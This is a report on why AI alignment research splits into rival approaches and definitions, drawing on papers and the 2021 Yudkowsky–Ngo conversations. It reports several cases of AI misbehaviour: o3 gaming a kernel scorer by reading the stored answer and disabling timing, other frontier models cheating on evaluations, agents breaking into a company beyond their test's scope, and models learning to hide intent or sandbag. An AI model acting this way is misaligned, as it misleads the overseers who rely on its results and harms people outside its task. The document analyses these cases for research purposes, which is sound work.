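# Why AI alignment research is divided into rival approaches, and whether it can become one field

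## The alignment problem and the main approaches to it

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend or value. People work on it in universities, AI companies and small nonprofits, and their daily work has little in common. Some prove theorems about idealised agents, some train language models, and some examine the internals of trained models. They define alignment in rival ways, but *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states the problem plainly as how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions.

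Alignment is difficult because people can convey their intentions to a machine only through an instruction, a score or a set of examples, and training fits the machine's behaviour to these rather than to the intentions themselves.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a clear case. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. A scoring program would time the kernel and compare its output with a correct answer computed beforehand. The model wrote code that searched the running scoring program for that answer and returned it instead of computing it. The code also switched off the synchronisation step on which the timing depended, so the kernel seemed to take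 almost no time.

o3 had not misread the task. When METR asked it whether the plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On a different task METR added instructions not to cheat, with almost no effect, and o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt described the work as helping scientists with real-world consequences (METR concedes that the scenario was contrived and that o3 might have acted differently had it believed the stakes). How often this happened varied a great deal. METR found it in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another set, where the model could read the whole scoring function.

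Later models have the same fault. In June 2026, METR detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same test setup (METR, 2026). METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considers neither estimate reliable.

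### How the approaches arose

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener was already warning about machines that people cannot interrupt and whose built-in purpose turns out to differ from the one people wanted. The first of the present approaches began with systems that did not exist yet. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wrote about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. They argued that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so by default a superintelligence would have reason to take resources that people are using, deceive its operators and resist changes to its design. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify good goals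 formally, and how to ensure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes.

They also set an unusual standard of success, which was a formal understanding of what problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system should solve it. They considered even extensive testing insufficient, because a system that intelligent may find plans its programmers never imagined. They used chess as an analogy. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mere mechanism could play it, but in 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves. Nobody can build the full tree, but without the idea of it nobody can explain why a practical shortcut should work. MIRI was looking for a similar ideal description of intelligence in general. One of its open problems concerns a machine whose goal is to fill the world with diamond, which the programmer has defined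 by its atomic structure. The problem is how the machine could still identify diamond if it came to model the world with quantum physics instead of atoms.

In 2016, MIRI retitled its older agenda "agent foundations" to help readers distinguish it from a second agenda it took up that year, on systems that resemble present-day machine learning. An update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) gives this reason for the change. The team planned to divide its time about evenly between the two agendas, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2016). So the split between foundational theory and work on learning systems existed within one small institute before most of today's field did.

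Computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, treated the problem as one of missing information. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models it as a game between a human and a robot. At each step, both see the state of the world, s, and choose their actions, h for the human and a for the robot. Both then receive the same reward, r(s, h, a; θ). The parameter θ represents what the human wants, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act.

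Their toy example shows why it isn't enough for a robot to watch a human acting for herself. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.51, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. If she considers only the value of her own items, she makes two paperclips. The robot starts out treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If it assumes she is an expert acting alone, it concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1, takes the average of 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips. The total reward is 92 × 0.51, or about 47. If she had made one of each, she would have lost 0.02 on her own items, but a robot that took this as a sign of near-indifference would have made 50 of each, for a total reward of 51. The two therefore do best when the human acts to teach the robot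 and the robot interprets her actions that way, which ordinary imitation leaves out.

Researchers now call these assistance games. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended them to several humans who want different things and may gain by misleading the robot. Research on these games continues, as in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026).

Also in 2016, a group from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to bring the subject into mainstream machine learning. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) thought that talk of superintelligence led to imprecise speculation. Olah (2016) made the same point in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which announced the paper for Google. The paper focused on accidents, using an office cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a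 vase because that is quicker (a side effect). If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera (reward hacking). It should treat a stray phone differently from a stray sweet wrapper, but cannot ask the owner about every object (scalable oversight). It should not experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), and habits it learned in the office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

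*Concrete Problems* also includes assistance games, as one of several ideas for avoiding side effects. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had offered them as a definition of the whole alignment problem, but here they were a possible tool for one of the paper's five problems. MIRI saw a fair amount of overlap between the paper and its own two agendas.

Oversight soon became a separate approach. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI published two methods for it, amplification and debate. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to AI assistants, and combines their answers. The combined answer is then used to train a stronger assistant. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one in the long run. Neither method has been decisively tested. According to *Automated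 alignment is harder than you think* (2026), methods that split hard tasks into parts may stop working beyond human level. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

Before large language models, alignment researchers had to imagine a general-purpose system or use simulated robots. From about 2020, they could question a general-purpose system directly. Developers began using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards those they prefer. Later they also began to describe the behaviour they wanted in documents called specifications or constitutions, and to train models on those. Most empirical alignment work, which older texts call "prosaic alignment", now studies large language models.

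### The approaches in 2026

The firm Arb Research reviews technical AI safety every year and records how each research agenda is supposed to help if it succeeds. The table draws mostly on its 2025 review. The reviewers describe themselves as non-specialists in almost all of the field and spent about two hours on each entry, though they asked 50 researchers to check the parts those researchers knew.

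| Approach | What it takes the problem to be | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Nobody can yet say exactly what goals, agency and reasoning are, or what it means for a superintelligence to be aligned | Mathematical results that hold for any capable system, and in the end a design that stays safe even when the system modifies itself |
| Scalable oversight | People cannot reliably judge the work of systems that outperform them | A method by which a weaker supervisor gets trustworthy work from a stronger system, with known limits |
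| Interpretability | Behaviour alone does not reveal what a model has learned or why it acts as it does | Enough understanding of a model's internals to predict what it will do in new situations and to detect deception |
| Training and character work on current models | Training data and rewards instil the wrong values and habits | Models that keep to a written standard, and to traits such as honesty, in situations their training did not cover |
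| Evaluations and deliberately misaligned test models | Developers do not know which dangerous abilities or tendencies a model has, or how these arise | Tests that find the problem before release, even in a model that can tell it is under test |
| Restricting and monitoring untrusted systems | A model may be misaligned despite everyone's efforts | Useful work from the model without serious harm |
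| Formal guarantees | No amount of testing covers every case | Quantified proof that a system's outputs meet a stated safety specification, given a stated model of the world |

The boundaries between the approaches are less clear than a table makes them look. For instance, some interpretability researchers want to reverse-engineer whole models, while others have given up on that goal and use whatever partial tools help with a practical problem.

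Many of the approaches in the table address different parts of the same problem. In the case of the kernel that did no work, someone who trains models would ask which rewards taught o3 to cheat. An oversight researcher would ask how a judge could have noticed a subtler trick, and an interpretability researcher would look for a trace of the cheating inside the model. Soares and Fallenstein would have recognised the problem, since their own example was a search algorithm that was told to build an oscillator but instead used the tracks of its circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. These people can all be right at once. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a list of 13 difficulties on the website of Arb Research's review, also suggests a division of labour. The reviewers match written specifications to the difficulty of stating human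 values precisely, and the monitoring of a model's written reasoning to the danger that a superintelligence fools its supervisors.

Researchers disagree mainly about how hard alignment will be. According to Arb Research, the usual method of adjusting models by their outputs assumes, among other things, that progress will be smooth, that dangerous capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment, and that models are not good at deception without practice. If all the assumptions hold, careful training and testing may be most of what is needed, and agent foundations is largely a distraction. If they don't, the same training could produce models that only look aligned, and the results that seemed to show progress would have misled everyone. Nobody has settled whether the assumptions hold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still classes alignment as an open scientific problem.

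### Paradigms, and four things a field can share

People debating this division use two terms from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm is the set of achievements, problems and standards that a scientific community takes as its common starting point. Newton's mechanics gave eighteenth-century physicists a paradigm, so they could work on detailed problems without arguing about first principles. A field is pre-paradigmatic when its schools still compete over foundations and none has won general acceptance. Kuhn's example was the study of light before Newton, when each writer started the subject from scratch and chose the experiments that suited him.

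Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic, and they disagree about whether it needs a paradigm. A paradigm in Kuhn's sense combines a shared vocabulary, problem, standards of evidence and theory, but a field can have some of these without the others.

Alignment researchers use "scalable oversight" to mean different things, so the term is not shared vocabulary. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of supervising a system when a human knows the right answer but cannot give it often enough. By 2026, the problem had become how to supervise systems that may be more capable than the evaluator, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for AI systems overseeing other AI systems. A method that solves the 2016 problem, such as asking the human fewer and better questions, may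 not help people supervise systems more capable than they are.

Sharing a problem also requires agreement on what a solution would have to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports a high level of expert agreement on research priorities. This is weaker evidence of agreement on what a solution requires than it may seem, because the document came out of a meeting held to find common ground, and its four headings (risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, control, and the resilience of society) are broad enough to include most of the approaches in the table. Two researchers can both want evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, but disagree about whether a model that passes them is aligned.

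That disagreement concerns standards of evidence, the rules by which a group decides that a result supports a claim. Suppose that the next generation of models cheats far less. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post, counts better compliance with written specifications as good news, so by its measures this would be progress, though perhaps not enough for the rising stakes. METR might take it as a warning. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it, and said that much less of it in future models could increase its concern, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. Soares and Fallenstein would not have accepted the falling rate as sufficient evidence, whether the models had improved or had learned to hide their cheating. More data of the same kind cannot resolve this disagreement. METR thinks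 that ruling out evasion would take deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing does not give.

Finally, a theory would explain why a system trained in a certain way behaves as it does, and would predict its behaviour in untested situations. No approach has such a theory that the others accept, but researchers can still use each other's work. Soares and Fallenstein, who argue that certain theoretical insights must come first where mistakes can kill people, grant that in many cases application has come before theory. Someone who counts how often a model cheats does not have to agree with its trainers about why it cheats, but they do have to agree on what counts as cheating. Changing that definition alone changes GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon from 11 hours to more than 270.

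## What researchers mean by "alignment"

Papers on alignment usually define the word in one sentence, and their definitions differ. Alignment may mean that AI systems act in accordance with human values, that they serve the goals their designers had in mind, or that the developer of an application can tune a model to the norms of the people who use it. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) collect these definitions and several others in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. They argue that the differences matter in practice because work that makes a system more aligned in one sense can make it less aligned in another.

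In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursued beneficial goals. The phrase "AI alignment" appeared around 2016 among a small group of people who worried that a very capable system might escape human control, and academics and companies adopted it over the next few years. Its meaning shifted after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. This language model could do many tasks but did not follow instructions. A user who wanted a translation had to type a list of examples, such as "Strawberry -> Fraise", and leave the last line unfinished. Developers then trained such models to follow instructions, and called this alignment too. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a blog post by a safety researcher, the word had meant getting an AI to want to do what people want, and it came to mean getting a language model to do what people want. A model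 that fails only because it doesn't know how to do a task is aligned in the first sense but not the second.

### Three ideals

To align something is to bring it into agreement with something else. Jha and colleagues therefore ask of any definition what has to be aligned and with what. They find three common pairs of answers, which they call ideals.

Under Task Reliability, an AI is aligned if it does what we want it to do, and misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short of the most competent outputs possible in at least one respect. This definition applies to behaviour that someone can measure on a task, and the standard is what the developers intend. Training a vision model to describe pictures accurately or a chatbot to invent fewer facts therefore counts as alignment. The OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, used the word this way when it called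 language models "not aligned with their users" because they could be untruthful, toxic or unhelpful. Taken literally, the definition counts any lack of skill as misalignment, so a chess program that plays a weak move is to that extent misaligned.

Under Social Judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society in the contexts where people use it. Judging this requires looking at the people and institutions around the system as well as the system itself, and the standard comes from outside the company that built it. A recommender system that maximises clicks may do exactly what its designers wanted and still be misaligned if it addicts users or makes politics more polarised. Jha and colleagues distinguish two sources of such harm: training data that is biased, unrepresentative or unreliable, and powerful or malicious people who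 use AI for their own ends. They acknowledge that people who raise these concerns do not always call them alignment.

Under Takeover Avoidance, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. The concern is future systems that match or exceed people at most tasks, and the outcomes they would steer towards. A system with aims that people would reject has a reason to hide them until nobody can interfere. Since no such system exists yet, researchers study substitutes, such as the apparent goals or preferences of current models. The definition is wider than the name suggests, because the click-maximising recommender arguably also optimises for an undesirable effect, though nobody expects it to seize power. In the rest of the paper, the fear of losing control sets this ideal apart, and this report uses the name in that narrower sense.

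The three are not meant as a complete list. Some proposals, such as "bidirectional" alignment between people and AI, seem to fit none of them.

### Two arguments that the ideals conflict

An AI system can cause harm through incompetence or through misdirected competence. Police forces have used software to predict crime, and critics object that it learns shallow or biased associations from its training data, which is a harm from incompetence. An AI takeover would be a harm from misdirected competence, since only a very capable system could manage it. Social harms can be of either kind. A highly persuasive model used by a propagandist, for example, is dangerous because it works well. Researchers who worry about incompetence will therefore want models that make fewer mistakes, while those who worry about takeover may object to the same work because it makes models more capable.

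The other argument distinguishes positive alignment, the properties we want a system to have, from negative alignment, the properties we want it not to have. Jha and colleagues prove that the two are logically equivalent, since a system that performs only acts its developers want performs no acts they don't want, and vice versa. The difference, they say, is in what people check. A test of whether a model solves certain mathematical problems has a fixed list of cases, but nobody can list every way the model might go wrong. A developer can therefore improve the model's test results while its behavior gets worse in ways the test doesn't cover.

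The paper's example is that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini invented more answers than GPT-4.5 on PersonQA, a test of facts about people, although training had made them better at mathematics. The comparison cannot show what caused the extra inventions, because the models differ in many ways besides their mathematical training. By the paper's own account, a model that invents facts also fails at Task Reliability, so the conflict here is between two parts of one ideal.

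OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that training a model not to write down reasoning that looks undesirable can leave the bad behaviour in place and teach the model to hide its intent. The written reasoning then looks better to users, but people watching for signs of an AI takeover have less evidence to go on.

The paper sums up its analysis in two small tables, combined here.

| Ideal | What has to be aligned | With what | Threat model | Positive or negative |
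|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | Locally measurable AI behaviours | Developers' intentions | Not applicable | Positive |
| Social Judiciousness | Deployed AI systems in realistic settings | Some external normative standard | Competence or incompetence | Negative |
| Takeover Avoidance | The optimisation target of future general or superintelligent systems | Targets that involve no takeover | Competence | Negative |

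A threat model is an account of how an AI system could cause harm. Jha and colleagues think Task Reliability isn't based on one, though they can imagine someone arguing that it is mainly about harms from incompetence.

### One change under all three ideals

Suppose an assistant often makes false statements about itself. It promises to email a document when it has no access to email, and it gives last year's prices as today's. Its developer trains it on accurate information about what it is, which tools it has, when its training data end and how people use it. The false statements become rarer, but the assistant has also gained what researchers call situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own position, how it can affect the world and how people are likely to react.

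The change is an improvement when judged by Task Reliability. According to *AI Alignment*, a survey of the field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), situational awareness helps a model better understand what people mean, finish the tasks within its ability and seek help with others.

It is probably also an improvement by the standard of Social Judiciousness, since false statements mislead people and spread. But a model that knows more about how people react to it may also be better at manipulating them on someone's behalf, so whether it is an improvement depends partly on who uses the model.

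The change may be a loss when judged by Takeover Avoidance. To hide something from testers, a model needs information about when it is being tested, what the testers are looking for and what they will do if they find it, and the developer has just taught it some of this. Ji and colleagues call situational awareness a "double edge component" because it also enables more advanced reward hacking and deception. Jha and colleagues add that an aware model may be better at sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. From this point of view, they write, lower hallucination rates may be undesirable without specific countermeasures.

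However, this last verdict depends on facts the example leaves out. If the model has no hidden aims and will not acquire any, its awareness does no harm. It also matters how the developer reduced the false statements. A model that learns to consult an encyclopaedia before answering questions about history becomes more truthful without learning anything about its testers. So only some techniques for making a model more truthful create the trade-off.

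Jha and colleagues give reasons to expect that improving one notion of alignment can worsen another, but they report no experiment in which this happened. They leave it to future research to find out how often interventions that reduce hallucination also increase the capabilities a model would need for scheming, and whether greater situational awareness goes together with a greater capacity for sandbagging. Others already cite the paper as if it had answered these questions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), for example, cites it as having shown that improving one notion of alignment can worsen another.

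### Do trade-offs rule out a single ideal?

Jha and colleagues consider the objection that one broad ideal of alignment could include all three of theirs. They reply that no single ideal can unify two others if a change brings us closer to one and further from the other. They compare the ideals of alignment to "red all over" and "green all over", which exclude each other, rather than to "red" and "square", which are different but compatible.

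A trade-off between ideals doesn't make them incompatible. A higher dose of chemotherapy kills more of a tumour but also more healthy tissue, so doctors have to balance efficacy against side effects, yet both matter to the single goal of making the patient well. Similarly, an assistant that does its tasks well, harms nobody's place in society and never tries to seize power is conceivable. The ideals conflict over the means of achieving them, and better techniques could reduce that conflict, as a more targeted drug does in medicine.

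They also reject the suggestion that the disagreement is purely about values. Almost no one wants an AI takeover, they argue, so researchers who put other ideals first must think a takeover is implausible, which is a disagreement about facts. This doesn't necessarily follow, because someone could think a takeover is possible and still hold that the people AI harms today come first. But if almost everyone wants to avoid a takeover, then avoiding one is already part of a goal the rival camps share.

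Medicine has a way to weigh benefits against harms, which alignment lacks. A clinical trial measures benefits and side effects in the same patients, and a patient can decide how much nausea a given chance of remission is worth. Weighing fewer false statements against a model that may be harder to catch out requires knowing how likely an AI takeover is, and researchers disagree about that. Two people could therefore accept the same broad ideal and still want opposite things done. The paper's title still holds despite this objection, because "AI alignment" does cover competing technical priorities, even if the argument against a unified ideal fails.

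Großmann describes a middle position held by Dai and Xiao, who think developers can manage conflicting objectives together without resolving the conflict. He agrees that this can produce useful systems, but points out that someone has to keep choosing between the objectives.

A more modest objection is that the ideals seldom conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues find this more plausible and concede much of it. Filtering a model's training data may serve both Takeover Avoidance and Social Judiciousness, with little loss of the abilities that matter for Task Reliability. Outside evaluations may catch a system that works against people, a backdoor that a dishonest developer has planted, or an unreliable product that a company wants to release too early.

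Jha and colleagues answer that evaluations vary so much that officials could order the wrong one. A regulator worried about demographic bias might get a test of whether the model can copy itself to other computers, or the reverse. The risk is real, since the EU's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing the ideals. But that mistake would come from unclear labelling, and the example doesn't suggest that the two tests work against each other. Jha and colleagues also say that anyone who claims the ideals are broadly complementary must give a positive argument. The same is true of anyone who claims that they often conflict, and the paper shows only that they sometimes could.

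Finally, they consider the objection that the paper has no data, and reply that one has to know what the disagreements are before measuring them. The citation study they mention found that two groups ignore each other, but such a study can't show whether the groups' goals are in tension. They are right, and nobody could have stated their two research questions without their distinctions. But answering those questions now requires experiments rather than further analysis of the word "alignment".

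### Earlier attempts to fix the word

Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known attempt to narrow the word. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he proposed that an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." If A buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A is still aligned because it was trying to do what H wanted. The definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability, so it is nearly the reverse of Task Reliability, under which buying the apples would count as misalignment. Christiano allowed that an aligned AI might build an unaligned one by mistake.

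Christiano had previously used the name "control problem", after the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and changed it when some people objected. The new name also covered slightly less, since locking an AI in a very secure box might control it but would not align it. He conceded that his definition was "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what it means for an AI system to try, and we cannot simply infer its motives from the objective it was optimised for. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, but few humans try to have as many children as possible. He thought "what H wants" was even harder to define. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, he used essentially the same definition under the name "intent alignment".

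If alignment is defined by intentions, researchers can judge an AI misaligned before they know the consequences of its actions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR called this a misalignment incident. One agent had noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and went on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Researchers can tell from this that the agent was not doing what its operators wanted, without measuring the damage.

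Großmann warns against calling a system misaligned because harm followed. An AI that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000 would have seemed aligned at the time. If Transformers later did great harm to society, a test based on consequences would classify the AI as misaligned in retrospect, though nothing about it had changed. Social Judiciousness has this problem because it judges systems by their effects on society without setting a date by which to judge them.

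Others proposed two terms instead of one narrow one: "aimability" for getting AI systems to do what their developer, owner or user intends, whether good or bad, and "goalcraft" for choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. On this view, most technical alignment research is about aimability, and researchers can work on it without knowing much about goalcraft, just as an engineer can improve a car's engine without knowing where the driver is going. The two terms would clear up a common confusion, since people use "aligned" to mean both "obedient" and "good". They would not help much with the conflict that Jha and her co-authors describe, because Task Reliability and Takeover Avoidance both fall mainly under aimability. Researchers who disagree about whether a more capable model is progress would still be using the same word.

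The two kinds of work may also depend on each other. Grietzer (2024), drawing on Jha's unpublished writings, doubts that engineers can first learn how to give an AI whatever goal others might later choose. A training method that works well for some goals may work badly for others, in which case engineers would need to know the goal before they could choose the method.

The same essay contains an earlier version of the argument that Jha later made with Svarc and Bagiński. Grietzer lists six problems, each of which some people call "the alignment problem":

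- preventing AI agents from taking over
- making the way AI systems process information intelligible to people
- making them good at solving problems as specified
- ensuring that they enhance human agency and do not erode it
- getting advanced agents to learn a human utility function, a mathematical summary of what people value
- ensuring good outcomes for society in the long run

He argues that treating any one of these as the central problem assumes a theory about how it relates to the other five, and that the word "alignment" hides that theory. His main example is a view he calls the Berkeley Model, according to which an advanced AI will try to take over unless it has learned human values, so teaching it those values solves everything else. He objects that people can be good friends without knowing everything their friends care about, and that a system may understand human values without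 caring about them. When mainstream researchers call their work on the third problem alignment, people who worry about takeover often dismiss it as capabilities work with a safety label. He thinks the two sides can make progress only if they state how they believe progress on the third problem affects the first.

A reader replying to the essay *The Problem with the Word Alignment* agreed that the word has drawbacks but saw no better one, and preferred a more specific term for each problem. Jha and her co-authors now similarly recommend qualified terms such as "preference alignment".

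Ji and colleagues define alignment much more broadly than Christiano does. They divide the field into forward alignment, which trains systems to meet a set of requirements, and backward alignment, which gathers evidence on whether the systems meet them, governs their use and revises the requirements for the next round of training. In the example of the assistant, the developer would train it to make fewer false claims, check whether it had become better at recognising when it was being tested, and perhaps add a requirement before training it again. This scheme can include all three ideals, which is some evidence that researchers can put them in one framework, but it does not determine which requirement should give way when two conflict.

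The new terms soon took on different meanings. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) stays fairly close to the survey. It uses "backward alignment" for the monitoring, evaluation and governance that limit harm even from imperfectly aligned systems, which includes much of what Christiano had left out of alignment. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) also takes the distinction from Ji and colleagues, but bases it on timing. Forward alignment happens before deployment, and backward alignment changes a trained model's parameters during or after deployment. If users complain and a company retrains a chatbot that is already in use, this is forward alignment in the survey's sense, because it is training, but backward alignment under the timing definition, because it happens after deployment. A safety test before release is backward alignment in the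 survey's sense and neither kind under the timing definition.

### Inner and outer alignment

Even researchers who share a threat model use some technical terms differently. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment". Training is a search for a model that scores well on an objective the developers have chosen, called the base objective. The search may find a model that itself works by searching, comparing possible plans against an objective of its own. The paper calls such a model a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective capture what the developers intend, and inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

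The inner problem arises because training selects models by their behaviour, not by the objective they use to choose it. If two objectives lead to the same behaviour on the training data, training cannot distinguish between them.

The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) first explains inner alignment loosely, as the question of whether an AI system robustly fulfils the objective it has been given. It then presents the 2019 version as a "relatively formal" definition of the same thing, but the same system can fail under the loose definition and not under the formal one. In CoinRun, a simple video game, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that normally lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end anyway. This is a failure of inner alignment by the loose definition, because the agent was competent and pursued the wrong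 thing. Under the 2019 definition, nobody can tell from the agent's behaviour whether inner alignment has failed, so someone has to look inside the network. If the network contains a search guided by an objective such as "reach the end", inner alignment has failed. If it has only learned habits, such as moving right and jumping over obstacles, it has no mesa-objective, and the term does not apply.

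A year later, Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who introduced the terms, tried to settle their meanings in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (2020). He kept "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers only and called the wider problem "objective robustness". He also redefined Christiano's term. Under his definition, an agent is intent aligned if perfectly pursuing the objective it appears to have would never lead it to do anything people would judge bad or dangerous. If it also pursues that objective well in new situations, it should never actually take such actions.

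One commenter tested Hubinger's scheme on a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. The scheme implies that this researcher is either badly motivated or bad at pursuing their aims in new situations, and the commenter could not see how either was true. Christiano's definition allows for this case because it does not imply that an aligned agent will avoid disasters. So by the end of 2020 "intent alignment" also had two meanings, and only one was meant to guarantee safety when combined with competence.

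Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objects to using the division between outer and inner alignment as a plan. The plan is to express what we want very precisely in a training objective, then train an AI on that objective so that it cares about nothing else. According to a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), Turner thinks that each step contains either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. Someone who agrees with him could accept every definition in the 2019 paper and still decline to work on either problem.

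## What published disputes show about the causes of the split

Two researchers can define alignment the same way, fear the same disaster and still think that the other's work fails to address the main problem. Yudkowsky and Christiano, for example, both worry that people will lose control of very capable AI, but they have long disagreed about how this would happen and what would prevent it. Rival definitions cannot explain this kind of disagreement. The researchers' own arguments, many of them public, are a better guide to its causes.

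In most of these arguments, people disagree about whether lessons from current models will carry over to superintelligence, whether anyone will get the chance to correct mistakes, and whether theory has to come before experiment. The second question seems to matter most, because people's answers to it largely determine how much they need from theory or from current models.

### The conversations of 2021

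In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, held two long typed conversations on Discord, moderated by Nate Soares of MIRI. MIRI published Ngo's and Yudkowsky's messages almost unedited. These conversations began a series that, according to MIRI's index, ran until late November and also included Christiano and Rohin Shah.

Ngo agreed that people would find it very hard to align an arbitrarily powerful AI. But he thought they might not have to, because at some point AIs will do most of the work, including alignment research. He expected AIs to understand the world much better than people do before they become good at seeking power. They could be more intelligent but less "agentic", by which he roughly meant lacking large-scale aims and the ability to pursue them for long. He cited GPT-3 as part of his evidence, because it could do a range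 of reasoning tasks but lost coherence over long runs.

Yudkowsky replied that these abilities are hard to separate. A system trained to drive red cars very well will also be able to drive blue cars, because both use the same skill. He thought that solving hard scientific problems and taking over the world also have a lot in common, since both require searching for actions that lead to a chosen result. A system that becomes good enough at one is liable to be good at the other. He called the patterns behind this general ability "deep", and thought that GPT-3 had instead memorised an enormous number of shallow ones.

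Ngo and Yudkowsky applied this idea to mathematics. Yudkowsky granted that a shallow system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorising patterns and searching widely. He said that if such a proof could save the world, he would switch to that research at once. But he couldn't think of a proof that would, and he considered science more dangerous than mathematics. A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments, which means choosing actions for their consequences, and people have to be able to understand and judge the results.

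He kept asking what the AI would be for because he expected that once someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, others would have it within three months to two years. One of them would then run it at a level that destroys the world. He concluded that whoever builds AGI first must use it to stop everyone else, which he called a pivotal act. His stand-in example, which he did not recommend, was to build self-replicating nanomachines that melt every graphics chip. He thought any AI capable of a pivotal act would also be dangerous, and that people would have to succeed "on the very first try in the dangerous regimes where one mistake kills you."

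Ngo objected that talk of pivotal acts assumes doom by default. He expected the first AIs of roughly human level to create wealth and scientific advances, and people to take AGI much more seriously as a result. He also suggested that a scientist AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might reason very well over that period but forget what it was doing after a week or a month, because nobody had trained it to have a long-term memory. Yudkowsky answered with Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, trained on about 380 tokens (pieces of text) at a time and could then handle about 4,000. He would not have been surprised if it had handled ten times more than that, while Ngo would have been "a little surprised". Their predictions about this specific measurement were quite close, but they disagreed about what followed from it.

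Current models don't settle this either. By METR's lower estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of about 11 hours, which would put it not far from the AI that Ngo described, although METR doesn't consider the figure reliable. But Yudkowsky also expected a period of roughly human-level AI before dangerous AI, and thought this period would probably last less than five years.

In the second conversation, Ngo imagined an AI that writes plans for hypothetical situations and never carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be somewhat safer, but pointed out that someone only has to give it the real situation as input. Ngo then asked whether training could produce an AI that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that if a system is designing nanomachines, spending 1% of its time on how to kill its operators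 is enough to be lethal.

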